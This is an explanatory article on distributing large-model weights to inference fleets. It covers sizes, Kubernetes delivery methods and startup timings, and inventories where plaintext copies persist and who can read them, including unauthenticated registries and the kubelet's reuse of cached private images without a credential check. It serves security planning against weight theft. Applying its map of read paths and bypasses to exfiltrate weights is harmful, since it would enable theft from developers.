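# How AI model weights are distributed to inference servers, and who can read the copies

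## How do a model's weights get from training to thousands of servers?

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, combines its input with these numbers, layer by layer, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers store the weights in files, and any program with permission to read those files can copy them. A company that sells access to a popular model runs it on many machines, often in several parts of the world, and the weights have to reach all of them.

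Weight files deserve more care than most data a company moves around its network. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out that rebuilding a leading model takes all the data, algorithms and computing power that went into the original, and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and hardware to run it, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. They can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

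### How large the files are

A model's size on disk is its number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A model with one trillion parameters takes 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter and 2 TB at 16 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits. Engineers call the number of bits per parameter the precision. Lowering it is called quantisation, which saves memory but loses some accuracy.

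Published models fit the rule well. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its files at 958.52 GB, or about 8 bits per parameter. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56 TB download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or roughly 4.5 bits each. Models often mix precisions. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, stores most of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8. *FlashBoot*, a study of fast weight loading (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lists the model at 805 GB.

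### Why every replica needs all of it

A replica is one running instance of a model that can answer requests on its own. Every token passes through every layer, so a replica needs all the layers to answer a request. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has hundreds of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. But the choice of experts changes from one token to the next, so the replica has to keep all of them available.

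A serving node is a server, usually with several GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), that loads the weights and answers requests. The weights have to be in the GPUs' own memory, and a large model does not fit on one GPU. Zhu and colleagues split V4 Pro across the four GPUs of a single node, with 217 GB on each. The four shares add up to more than the 805 GB on disk because each GPU keeps a copy of the weights outside the experts, and because the layout that runs fastest takes more space than the one used for storage.

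If a model is too large for one node, several nodes can share one replica. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a 427 GB model running across machines with 69, 239 and 338 GB of memory. This took about 90 network round trips per token position, and a seven-token answer took more than ten minutes, including set-up. Commercial fleets avoid such delays by using much faster links between nodes.

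One public figure for the size of a real fleet comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 GPUs, with roughly four in five running the model to generate training material. As an illustration, if those 8,400 GPUs each held a quarter of a model the size of V4 Pro, the fleet would contain 2,100 complete copies, or about 1.7 million gigabytes.

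### The parts of a serving fleet

The program that runs the model usually runs in a container, which packages it with its files and gives it its own share of the machine's processor and memory. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are, according to Kubernetes' *Overview*. Most of the work described below assumes the use of Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014. Kubernetes starts containers across a group of machines, restarts the ones that fail and attaches storage to them. It places containers in units called pods, and a model replica typically runs as one pod.

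Servers download the weight files from either object storage or an artifact registry. Object storage is a cloud service that keeps files in named "buckets" and delivers them over the network. An artifact registry stores and delivers versioned files. Companies built registries for container images, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, now promotes them for models too. Many inference servers have a local NVMe drive, a fast solid-state disk inside the machine.

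Kubernetes can automatically add pods as load rises, and if no machine has room for them, a node autoscaler rents new machines from the cloud provider. Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* also describes the reverse, in which load falls and the surplus pods are removed, then the machines they ran on. A new machine normally starts without the model on it.

### One model, step by step

Training ends with a final checkpoint. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a checkpoint as the weight files plus the configuration and tokenizer files that a server needs to run the model. The tokenizer maps text to tokens.

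Engineers then convert the weights by quantising them and cutting them into the shares that individual GPUs will hold. In Zhu and colleagues' version, a preparation job loads the checkpoint once, with the same settings the replicas will use, and writes each GPU's share back to disk as continuous blocks in the same byte order as GPU memory. Every later start can then copy the blocks without rearranging them. The prepared files suit only one arrangement of GPUs, so a company that changes the arrangement has to prepare new files from the checkpoint, which is a good reason to keep both.

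The converted files go into a bucket or a registry. Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue for the registry in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*. In their design, a packing tool lists each weight file by its digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies and verifies the content. Engineers can upload to the registry, but inference services can only download from it. The paper contrasts this with ad hoc scripts, manual copying between buckets, and unsecured shared filesystems. Qi, Zhang and Zhou maintain the software they recommend, and many companies use plain buckets.

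The registry that Qi and colleagues describe can synchronise automatically with other registries, for instance from a central one to one near the serving nodes, so that a node need not fetch a terabyte from another continent. The node then downloads the model to its own drive. In Qi and colleagues' example, 500 nodes each need a 1 TB model, and a single source would have to send out 500 TB, so they have nodes pass pieces to each other. They also have the registry push the model onto chosen nodes before scaling begins, so that a new replica can load it from the local disk straight away.

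On the node, the serving program reads the files into host memory, the server's ordinary working memory, and then copies them to the GPUs. The operating system tends to keep the files it has read in memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after the first read of a 16 GB model, later reads ran at about 10 GB per second whether the file was on a network filesystem or local storage, because the data came from memory either way.

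Some systems skip most of this chain. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), new weights go directly from the training GPUs to every GPU in the inference fleet, without passing through host memory or remote storage. Zhu and colleagues copied a loaded model from one node's GPUs to the next node's, filling eight more replicas in about a third of a second.

### Why copies sit close to the GPUs

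Weights take longer to load with each step away from the GPU, usually much longer. In the rack that Zhu and colleagues tested, one GPU's 217 GB share takes about 0.3 seconds to arrive from another GPU and 1.2 seconds from host memory. Reading a whole copy from the node's drives takes around a minute. Remote storage can be much slower still. With memory emptied first, *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports 34.7 MB per second from a shared network filesystem and 130 MB per second from local block storage. At those speeds, a 16 GB model takes nearly eight minutes to load from the network filesystem and about two from block storage.

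Servers have to load model weights repeatedly. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists the reasons: providers keep more models than they have GPUs for and swap them on demand, bursts of requests call for extra replicas, every update to the weights forces a reload, and crashed replicas have to start again. The company pays for the hardware during each load. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes new instances competing for network bandwidth during a scale-up while the GPUs assigned to them wait for data. It proposes a shared cache, in memory or on solid-state drives, between the bucket and the nodes.

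### Measuring the difference: the KServe study

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) compares how long three methods take to get a model to a pod in KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. With object-storage download, a helper program fetches the files into temporary space each time a pod starts. The other two methods package the model as a container image, which the node downloads and keeps. The sidecar method runs that image as a second container next to the model server. With an image volume, Kubernetes attaches the image directly to the server as a read-only folder.

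Kliukovkin used files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits per parameter, and measured the time from launching the pod to its first successful prediction. Each figure is the median of ten runs, or five at the largest size.

| Delivery path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | first on the node | 38.6 s | 443.4 s | 4,585.5 s |
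| Image volume | later, image on the node | 11.5 s | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Sidecar | first on the node | 59.6 s | 363.3 s | 4,603.0 s |
| Sidecar | later, image on the node | 15.4 s | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Object storage | first on the node | 39.6 s | 137.8 s | 2,318.8 s |
| Object storage | later, downloads again | 30.0 s | 128.4 s | 2,441.6 s |

Once a node has the image, startup time no longer depends on the model's size. A 70B-class model starts in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes to download it again. On the first start, however, the image paths take about twice as long as the plain download at 140 GB. At 14 GB they take 2.6 to 3.2 times as long, but the storage server already had that file in memory, which sped up the download. The image paths are slower because the node writes the compressed image layer to disk and then unpacks it on the same drive, whereas the download writes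 the data once.

The 208-fold gap should not be generalized, because every test ran on one cloud machine, where the node, registry and bucket shared a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. There is also a possible bias, since Kliukovkin wrote the image-volume feature that performed best, though he released the raw data. His follow-up, *The Lazy Pod That Lies* (2026), used two machines with fast local drives and found a smaller gap. A 140 GB download took 461 seconds in a single run. First starts from an image took 392 to 573 seconds, depending on the packaging, so the earlier twofold penalty had mostly disappeared. Starts with the image already on the node took about 11 seconds, roughly forty times faster than the download.

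The follow-up also tested fetching the image on demand, where the pod starts at once and data arrives only as the program reads it. With a 140 GB model file, the first prediction took 17.6 seconds. This overstates the method's benefit, because the real model in the test was tiny and the rest of the file was filler that the first prediction didn't read. A language model has to read all its weights before it can answer, and reading all of a 14 GB image this way took 105 seconds, longer than the 72 seconds for an ordinary first start.

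For the same reason, neither study timed the loading of weights into GPUs, and a real language model would need well over 11.7 seconds. Kim and colleagues measured startup times of 57 to 85 seconds for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with the file already on a local drive. Reading the weights took only 5–11% of that time, and compiling the model and setting up the serving program took most of the rest. So, at least for models of that size, delivery takes most of the startup time when the file is far away, but a much smaller share when it is near.

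### What the speed costs

A company has good reason to keep the weights as close to the GPUs as it can, but this makes them harder to keep secret. The 11.7-second start is possible only because the node keeps the full 140 GB after the pod that first needed it has gone. If the files are not encrypted, anyone who reaches that copy can use it without another key. Loading models onto nodes in advance puts such copies on machines that have not yet served a request. Fetching on demand also creates a cache, and Kliukovkin found that in one of the two systems he tested, cached data survived the standard command for removing images.

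Keeping fewer copies does not obviously limit who can read the weights. Kim and colleagues propose keeping a single copy in a memory pool that every server in the cluster reads in place. This made startup four to five times faster on two test servers sharing an emulated pool, but it also means every server attached to the pool can read the weights. Copying between GPUs similarly requires one node to be able to read another's GPU memory directly. Each measure that shortens startup seems to leave another copy somewhere or let something else read an existing one, and the engineers who choose between them mostly look at startup time.

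## Where do readable copies remain, and who can read each one?

Copies of a model's weights can be left in nine kinds of place between the end of training and the model's first answer to a user. Most are plaintext copies, meaning that anyone who obtains one can run the model without another key. A read path is any way a person, program or machine can obtain a plaintext copy, such as an engineer's login or the credential a server uses to download files. The number of copies depends on how the company delivers the model, and the number of read paths depends on who and what has permission to reach those copies. A company can reduce either number without changing the other.

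### What storage encryption hides

The large cloud storage services encrypt everything they store, so a company can truthfully say that its weights are encrypted at rest. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, Amazon's object storage service, S3, encrypts each file with a unique key while writing it to disk, then encrypts that key with a root key. S3 has done this automatically for every new upload since January 2023. It decrypts a file when someone with permission requests it, so they can read it exactly as they would an unencrypted file. The same is true for anyone using a presigned URL, a link that carries its own permission.

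Someone who steals a drive from the data centre therefore gets scrambled data, because the drive does not hold the root key. An engineer's stolen login does expose the model, because S3 decrypts the file for any valid request. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including passwords and keys, through an Azure access token that granted more access than intended. Encrypting the drives could not have prevented this, because the token made its holder an authorised reader.

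A company can keep the key in AWS's Key Management Service, which has its own access rules and logs key use, so a reader needs permission to use the key as well as to read the file. This helps when someone opens a storage bucket to too many people. It does little to restrict the accounts that need the weights for their work, because those accounts must have both permissions. Amazon's managed shared filesystems also decrypt data automatically as machines read it. The company can instead encrypt the files before uploading them. AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption* explains that S3 then stores the encrypted file like any other object, so it can return only the encrypted version.

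### The inventory

The table covers an ordinary set-up, in which the company relies only on the storage provider's encryption. A service account is an identity that a program uses to log in. An administrator is someone with full control of a machine or service.

| Place | How long the copy lasts | Does encryption at rest hide it from a logged-in reader? | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
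| Training checkpoint store | Until someone deletes it, often long after the model's release | No | Researchers, training and conversion jobs, storage administrators |
| Conversion machine | As long as the job, or longer if temporary files stay on disk | No | Engineers who run the job, its service account, the machine's administrators |
| Registry and regional replicas | Until the company removes that version in every region | No | Every serving node's credential, the account that synchronises regions, registry administrators |
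| Backups | As long as the retention schedule sets, even if the original is gone | Only if the backup has its own key and the reader lacks it | The backup service account, staff who can restore files |
| Build caches | Until the build system clears them | No | The build system, and other build jobs that share the cache |
| Shared filesystem | Until someone deletes it | No | Programs with file permission on any machine that mounts it, storage administrators |
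| Node drive | Until the node clears it or the company wipes the drive | No, once the machine has unlocked the drive | The model server, node administrators, any container with access to the node's files |
| Host page cache | Until the operating system reuses the memory or restarts | No, because the data in memory is already decrypted | The same programs and people as for the node drive |
| GPU memory | While the model server runs | No, because disk encryption does not cover memory | The model server, node administrators, and in some set-ups other workloads |

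When a company rents its servers, the cloud operator is also a possible reader of every copy. The operator runs the service that decrypts stored files, controls the host machines that run the customer's virtual machines, and has physical access to the hardware. Contracts, staff rules and logs limit what its employees do with that access, but the customer can check little of this directly.

Copies that nobody is using are easy to overlook. If engineers pack the model into a container image, the weights can end up in the build cache, which stores intermediate files so that the build system need not repeat work. The operating system also keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, so it can hold a copy of the weights that nobody chose to put there and that appears on no list of files. RAND warns about old checkpoints left over from training and "temporary" copies that a researcher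 made and forgot. Attackers once got into a less secure environment outside production where Uber kept backups of its user databases.

The readable copy in GPU memory is the hardest to eliminate, because the chips need the weights for every token. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights stay there in plaintext for as long as the model is running. This is true even on GPUs with confidential computing, which uses hardware to prevent the host from reading a workload's memory. The hardware controls which software can read the GPU's memory and encrypts data travelling to and from the chip, but it doesn't encrypt the weights in that memory.

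Jain and colleagues list three further kinds of reader on rented hardware. Another customer's machine, or a host outside the deployment, might reach the GPU's memory over a shared network or through altered driver software. Another customer's GPU on the same high-speed fabric might read the memory directly. A person with physical access might attach a probe. Earlier experiments support part of this list. In one, researchers rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server's processor and its GPU. In another, they copied GPU memory at high speed without interrupting the model. The case for another customer's GPU as a reader is more tentative. The contract affects which of these readers apply, since a company that rents whole racks shares equipment with fewer customers. Software flaws can also temporarily expose GPU memory to more readers. RAND cites LeftoverLocals,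 a flaw from January 2024 that let one program on a machine read another program's GPU memory.

### Copies and readers in one fleet

In this hypothetical example, a company serves a 1 TB model from 500 serving nodes in three regions, with one replica on each node. Each node keeps the model on its own drive and has enough spare memory for the operating system to cache the whole file.

Before the model reaches any serving node, there are already 11 copies:

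- 1 final checkpoint
- 1 copy left on the conversion machine
- 3 registry copies, one in each region
- 2 backups, one of the checkpoint store and one of the registry
- 1 copy in a build cache
- 3 copies on shared filesystems, one in each region, which engineers use for testing

Each of the 500 nodes then holds three more copies, one on its drive, one in its page cache and one in its GPUs' memory, which adds 1,500. The total is 1,511 copies, so one terabyte of weights takes up about 1,500 terabytes of storage and memory.

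The company has granted eight permissions that lead to these copies.

| Permission (illustration) | Who or what holds it | Copies each holder can open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkpoint store | 40 researchers, 1 conversion job | 1 |
| Log in to the conversion machine | 5 engineers | 1 |
| Download from the registries | 500 nodes, 5 engineers | 3 |
| Restore backups | 4 administrators | 2 |
| Read the build cache | 20 engineers | 1 |
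| Read the shared filesystems | 30 test machines | 3 |
| Run as the model server | 500 server programs | 3, all on the server's own node |
| Administer the serving fleet | 10 engineers | 1,500 |

The fleet has 1,115 read paths, counting each holder of each permission as one. People hold 84, and machines or programs hold the other 1,031. The count excludes the cloud operator and everyone with physical access, and the company does not know how many people these groups include.

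Permission to administer the serving fleet gives access to 1,500 of the 1,511 copies, far more than any other permission. Whoever fully controls a Kubernetes cluster can run programs on any node and give them access to its files and devices, so they can read copies on drives, in page caches and in GPU memory. The owner of the company's cloud account can grant itself the other permissions and so read all 1,511. RAND notes that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, have left their Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password.

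Every copy is the whole model, so any one of the 40 researchers who can read the checkpoint store could take as much as a fleet administrator who can read 1,500 copies. To keep a permission from being used to steal the model, the company would have to clear or watch every place that permission opens. That is one storage bucket for a researcher and every serving node for a fleet administrator.

The number of copies and the number of readers can also change independently. If the nodes stopped keeping local files and loaded the model from the network straight into GPU memory, the number of copies would fall from 1,511 to 511 and every start would be slower. There would still be 1,115 read paths, because the same ten engineers could still reach the GPUs. If the company instead kept every copy but gave each administrator access to only one region, each would reach about 500 copies instead of 1,500.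 Adding five on-call engineers with fleet-wide access would add five read paths and no copies. Adding 100 nodes would add 300 copies and 200 read paths without adding any people.

The count also applies only to one point in time. If the company replaces nodes, the drives that have held the model will outnumber the running nodes.

### What RAND recommended in 2024

Many people in AI security use the terms of a 2024 report by RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*. At least one AI developer has based its planned security measures on it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies, and collected 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories:

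- running unauthorised code
- misusing real credentials
- undermining the access control system
- getting around the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means bribing, pressuring or planting staff

Extra, less secure copies fall into RAND's fourth category. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with otherwise thorough security can still have its weights stolen through a forgotten copy.

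The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The report sets a security level for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows the measures that most affect where copies remain and who can read them.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main measures for copies and readers |
|---|---|---|
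| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights where feasible, limit access to the staff groups concerned, log each access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only, put the keys in a key management system, track copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places, cap the number of people with access, block direct reading |
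| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate weight storage, cap its output in hardware, use confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND calls centralising the weights a prerequisite for many other controls. At SL2, staff may not turn the weights into an ordinary file on any filesystem they like, and the company must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search for them. At SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve setting up a new data centre or duplicating a production model. They can approve a fixed number of copies in advance, which makes the rule workable for a serving fleet, though in the illustration the approval would have to cover 1,500 copies on nodes.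 A fleet of 500 nodes fits the idea of a few central places only if the whole fleet counts as one place.

SL3 also caps the number of people with access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The illustrative fleet would break the limit on copying, because its 40 researchers can read the checkpoint store directly and so copy it. Cutting that number would not be enough to reach SL3, which lets even authorised users read a copy directly only on the isolated network.

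The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some were certain that weights cannot be secure unless the company limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because people are less of a risk if they can use the weights but not copy them. It describes three kinds of interface.

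The first is a service that security staff have reviewed. In production, it might accept only text and return only tokens. The review has to consider repeated use, since a function that returns a single weight is harmless if called once but reveals the whole model if someone calls it for every weight.

The second kind lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 1% of the weights' size, or a monthly quota of 1 GB for each of about 50 accounts. For a 1 TB model, the first allows 10 GB a year across all accounts and the second allows 600 GB. Under the quota, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take out the whole file, but someone controlling all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief can store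 the weights at lower precision and may not need all of them. That would cut the 20 months to two months or less. The quota therefore protects well against one insider but much less well against someone who has taken over many accounts.

The third kind is an isolated room, where engineers can do anything with the weights but cannot connect to a network or carry devices in or out. It gives researchers the most freedom, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people. RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give the user full access and so fit none of the three kinds.

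Experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Their opinions on stopping the most capable states ranged from SL3 being enough to no system being a serious obstacle. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard.

### What RAND has added since

The 2024 report, now more than two years old, described SL5 as out of reach and confidential computing as promising but not ready for production.

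RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of every kind and comes with a tool that suggests controls based on a company's answers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has a short list of deployment controls: encrypting the weights, restricting access by role, and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices. RAND's full list adds a central inventory of models in production, separate network segments for systems that process weights, checks for tampering, and regular backups in secure locations.

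A central inventory is a sensible first step for a company that has never counted its copies. The guide lists backups as a defence against model theft, whereas the 2024 report treats a neglected backup as one of the extra copies that attackers look for. Backups protect a company from losing its weights, but each one is another copy to guard. The guide also does not limit how many people may have access, and its rule about servers treats one registry and 500 node drives the same.

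In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues kept the 2024 levels for weights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and built a second scale on top of them for research ideas. They argue that weights are easier to protect than ideas because weights are files in well-defined locations. That is a fair comparison with knowledge in researchers' heads, but a large serving fleet can have hundreds of these locations.

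Protection for weights in use is still incomplete. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a cross-industry group of around 40 people that aims to make SL5 an option for American AI companies within three years.

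RAND has become more optimistic about SL5. In August 2026, its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built facilities at that level and argued that companies could build them now with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses devices that let data travel in only one direction. Operators have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints limit their use elsewhere.

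## What happens when weights are packed into a container image?

The simplest way to get a model onto a serving node is to put the weights in the same container image as the program that runs them. The node downloads one package from a registry the company already operates, and later starts are quick because the image is still on the node's drive, as Kliukovkin's timings showed. But engineers developed container images for programs, which are usually small and often not secret. Registries and nodes can store images in ways that leave the weights inside readable for longer, and by more people, than the company intended.

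### Layers and digests

Most companies use the image format of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry standards body. Docker describes an OCI image as a set of layers plus two small files, a configuration file and a manifest. Each layer is an archive of changes to a filesystem, usually compressed. The configuration file gives the order of the layers and the settings for running the program, and the manifest lists everything in the image by digest. To start a container, the node stacks the layers in order and presents the result to the program as one set of folders.

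A layer's digest depends on every byte of its content, so changing the layer changes the digest. The manifest's own digest therefore identifies the entire image, and a node that requests an image by digest can check that it received exactly that image. A tag such as "v1.2" is a label that the image's owner can move to another image. Digests help detect tampering, but a layer with a correct digest is still as readable as any other archive.

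### Why deleted weights stay in the image

Layers cannot change, so deleting a file in a later build step only adds a marker, called a whiteout, that hides the file from the running program. The earlier layer still contains the file, and everyone who downloads the image gets that layer.

Suppose an engineer packs a 70-billion-parameter model into a container image. The build installs the serving program, copies in the original 16-bit weights, quantises them to 4 bits and then deletes the originals to save space.

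| Layer (illustration) | What the build step does | Size of the layer | What the program sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installs the serving program | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| 2 | Copies in the 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 150 GB |
| 3 | Writes the 4-bit weights and deletes the 16-bit ones | 35 GB | 45 GB |

The program can access only 45 GB of files, but the image is 185 GB because the deleted 16-bit weights are still stored in layer 2. An engineer who looks inside the running container finds only the 4-bit weights, but anyone with permission to download the image also gets the 16-bit weights. These are more accurate, and the company would use them to make other versions.

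Engineers usually fix this in one of two ways. They can copy the original weights, convert them and delete the originals in a single build step, so that the layer records only the result. Or they can convert the weights in a temporary image and copy only the finished files into the final one, which is called a multi-stage build. Neither fix changes an image that is already in the registry, so the company has to delete that image as well.

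If a build uses a saved credential to download weights from a private bucket, the credential also stays in the image even if a later step deletes it. This can be worse than leaving one model behind, because the credential may give access to every other model in the bucket.

### Where the weight layer ends up

Building an image and deploying it leaves the weight layer in at least four kinds of place:

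- **The build machine.** It keeps the finished image and a build cache of intermediate layers. A multi-stage build removes the original weights from the final image but can leave them in this cache.
- **The registry.** Companies often release a new version by moving a tag to a new image. The old image then has no tag, but anyone with download permission can still fetch it by digest until a cleanup rule or an administrator removes it. Even then the weights may stay, because the registry keeps a layer as long as any remaining image uses it.
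- **Mirrors.** Regional copies of the registry and caching proxies may have their own cleanup schedules, so a deletion in the central registry does not necessarily reach them.
- **Each node's image store.** This is the folder where the container runtime, the program that downloads and runs containers, keeps its layers. A widely used runtime called containerd keeps the compressed archive as well as the unpacked files unless an administrator changes a setting, so one drive can hold the same weights twice.

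### Registries without a password

Download permissions only matter if the registry checks them. In *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned every public IPv4 address and found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but had no authentication turned on. They analysed 3,579 registries and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different models.

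Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. The examples come from companies that sell face recognition and traffic monitoring to cities. Such models are usually far smaller than a leading language model, so the study is better evidence of how often companies leave registries open than of a threat to the largest models. Oliveira and Fiser report that the number of AI images has risen from zero in 2023, but their earlier scan covered only registries hosted by cloud providers, so part of the rise may come from searching more widely.

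About 71% of the open registries (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from the servers' responses without uploading anything. An independent researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded with 3,719. An intruder with upload access could replace a company's model with an altered one. A node would accept the replacement if it requested the image by tag, but not if it requested it by digest.

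The remedy is to require authentication from the beginning, even for test registries, and to keep private registries off the public internet. Oliveira and Fiser also recommend encrypting images at rest. Encryption would not have protected the images in these registries if the registries decrypted them for each download, because anyone could download them.

### When a node deletes an image

The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages each node, checks every five minutes for images that no container on the node is running, according to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*. By default, it deletes these unused images only when the disk is more than 85% full, starting with the one that has gone longest without use, and stops when disk usage falls to 80%.

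These defaults suit a node that runs many small programs, but on a node with large drives they can preserve old models for months. For example, a node might have 7.68 TB of space for images and receive a new 1 TB model every month. Cleanup starts at about 6.5 TB, so if the node stores only the unpacked model files, the kubelet deletes nothing until the seventh model arrives. It then removes the oldest model and keeps six, five of which are no longer in service.

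Administrators can lower the thresholds or set a maximum age for unused images, which the kubelet then enforces even when there is plenty of disk space. Kubernetes leaves the age limit off by default, so a company that wants old weights removed has to set one. The next time the node needs a removed model, it has to download the image again, which is slow.

### Starting a container from someone else's image

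An image that stays on a node may also be accessible to programs without permission to download it. Kubernetes' *Images* explains how a container's pull policy determines whether the node contacts the registry. Under "Always", the node contacts the registry every time the container starts, and the registry checks the credentials. Under "IfNotPresent", the node downloads the image only if it does not already have it. Under "Never", the node uses a local copy or fails.

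For more than ten years, Kubernetes did not check credentials under the last two policies if the image was already on the node. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), a node downloads a private image for a pod with the right credential. A second pod, from a different team and with no credential, is later assigned to the same node and requests the same image. The kubelet finds the image on the drive and starts the second pod from it. If the image contains weights, the second team can read them.

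The second team needs permission to run pods in the cluster, and its pod has to run on a node that holds the image. So the problem matters most in clusters that several teams or customers share. It matters less on nodes dedicated to one model server, although those usually run monitoring and maintenance pods too.

Good practice made the problem more likely. Kubernetes recommends identifying images by digest or by a specific version tag, so that every pod runs the same code. If the engineer does not set a pull policy, Kubernetes defaults to "IfNotPresent" for images identified in either of these ways, and to "Always" for images tagged "latest".

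The older remedy was to force every pod to use the "Always" pull policy. This uses little bandwidth, because a node that already has the layers fetches only the manifest, which is a few kilobytes. But no pod can start if the registry is down. Kubernetes also advises moving sensitive data out of images and into Secrets, its storage for passwords and keys. Model weights are too large for a Secret, which can hold only about 1 MB.

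### How KEP-2535 closes the gap, and its release status

Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021), a formal enhancement proposal, makes the kubelet check credentials for images that it already has. The kubelet writes a record before each download. After a successful download, it replaces this record with one containing a hash of the credential and the name and location of the Secret it came from. When another pod requests the image, the kubelet compares the pod's credential with the records. If the credential or its Secret matches, the pod starts without any contact with the registry. If neither matches, the kubelet checks with the registry whether the credential is valid or, under the "Never" policy, does not start the container.

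Without the first record, a crash in the middle of a download might leave an image that looks as if somebody had installed it deliberately. If the kubelet cannot read a record, it treats the record as missing and checks again.

An administrator can choose between four settings:

| Setting | Which images on the node a pod can use without a credential check |
|---|---|
| NeverVerify | All images, as before |
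| NeverVerifyPreloadedImages (default) | Images that something other than the kubelet put on the node |
| NeverVerifyAllowlistedImages | Only those preloaded images that the administrator has listed |
| AlwaysVerify | None |

The 2021 proposal for this change aimed for a first trial in Kubernetes v1.23, but the trial version did not come out until v1.33, in 2025. Since v1.35 the feature has been in beta and on by default. Kubernetes (2026) does not list it among the features that became stable in v1.37, released on 26 August 2026, so it is still in beta in early December. The next release, v1.38, is due on 16 December.

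Even with the feature on, other pods may be able to use the weights, because the default setting exempts preloaded images. Qi, Zhang and Zhou recommend loading models onto nodes ahead of time for fast scaling, and if the loading tool bypasses the kubelet, every pod on the node can use the image. Images that were on the node before the upgrade also count as preloaded, because the kubelet has no record of downloading them. Kubernetes advises removing any that should not be exempt before turning the feature on.

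Node-wide credentials are a bigger gap for a serving fleet. If the kubelet downloads an image with the node's own credential, it marks the image as available to every pod on that node. The illustrative fleet in the previous section works this way, with one registry credential for each of its 500 nodes, so KEP-2535 would change nothing there. The alternative is to give each workload its own credential. A Kubernetes feature that reached beta in v1.34 lets the kubelet download an image using the pod's service account and record which account it used (Kubernetes, 2025). A pod with a different account then has to pass the registry's check. An administrator can withdraw access to images already on nodes by deleting the account and recreating it, which gives it a new internal identifier that no longer matches the records.

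Withdrawing access is harder with ordinary registry passwords. The kubelet continues to accept a credential that once worked for an image, even after the credential expires. Kubernetes' documents disagree about replaced passwords. The proposal treats a new password in the same Secret as a match, while *Images* says that it makes the node contact the registry again. Under both, the old password still works for images already on the node, so changing a leaked registry password can't be relied on to protect those copies. The proposal recommends the "Always" policy to anyone worried about expired credentials.

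None of this restricts people who administer the node. The kubelet checks credentials when it starts a container, but an administrator can open the image store's files directly.

### Packing the weights separately

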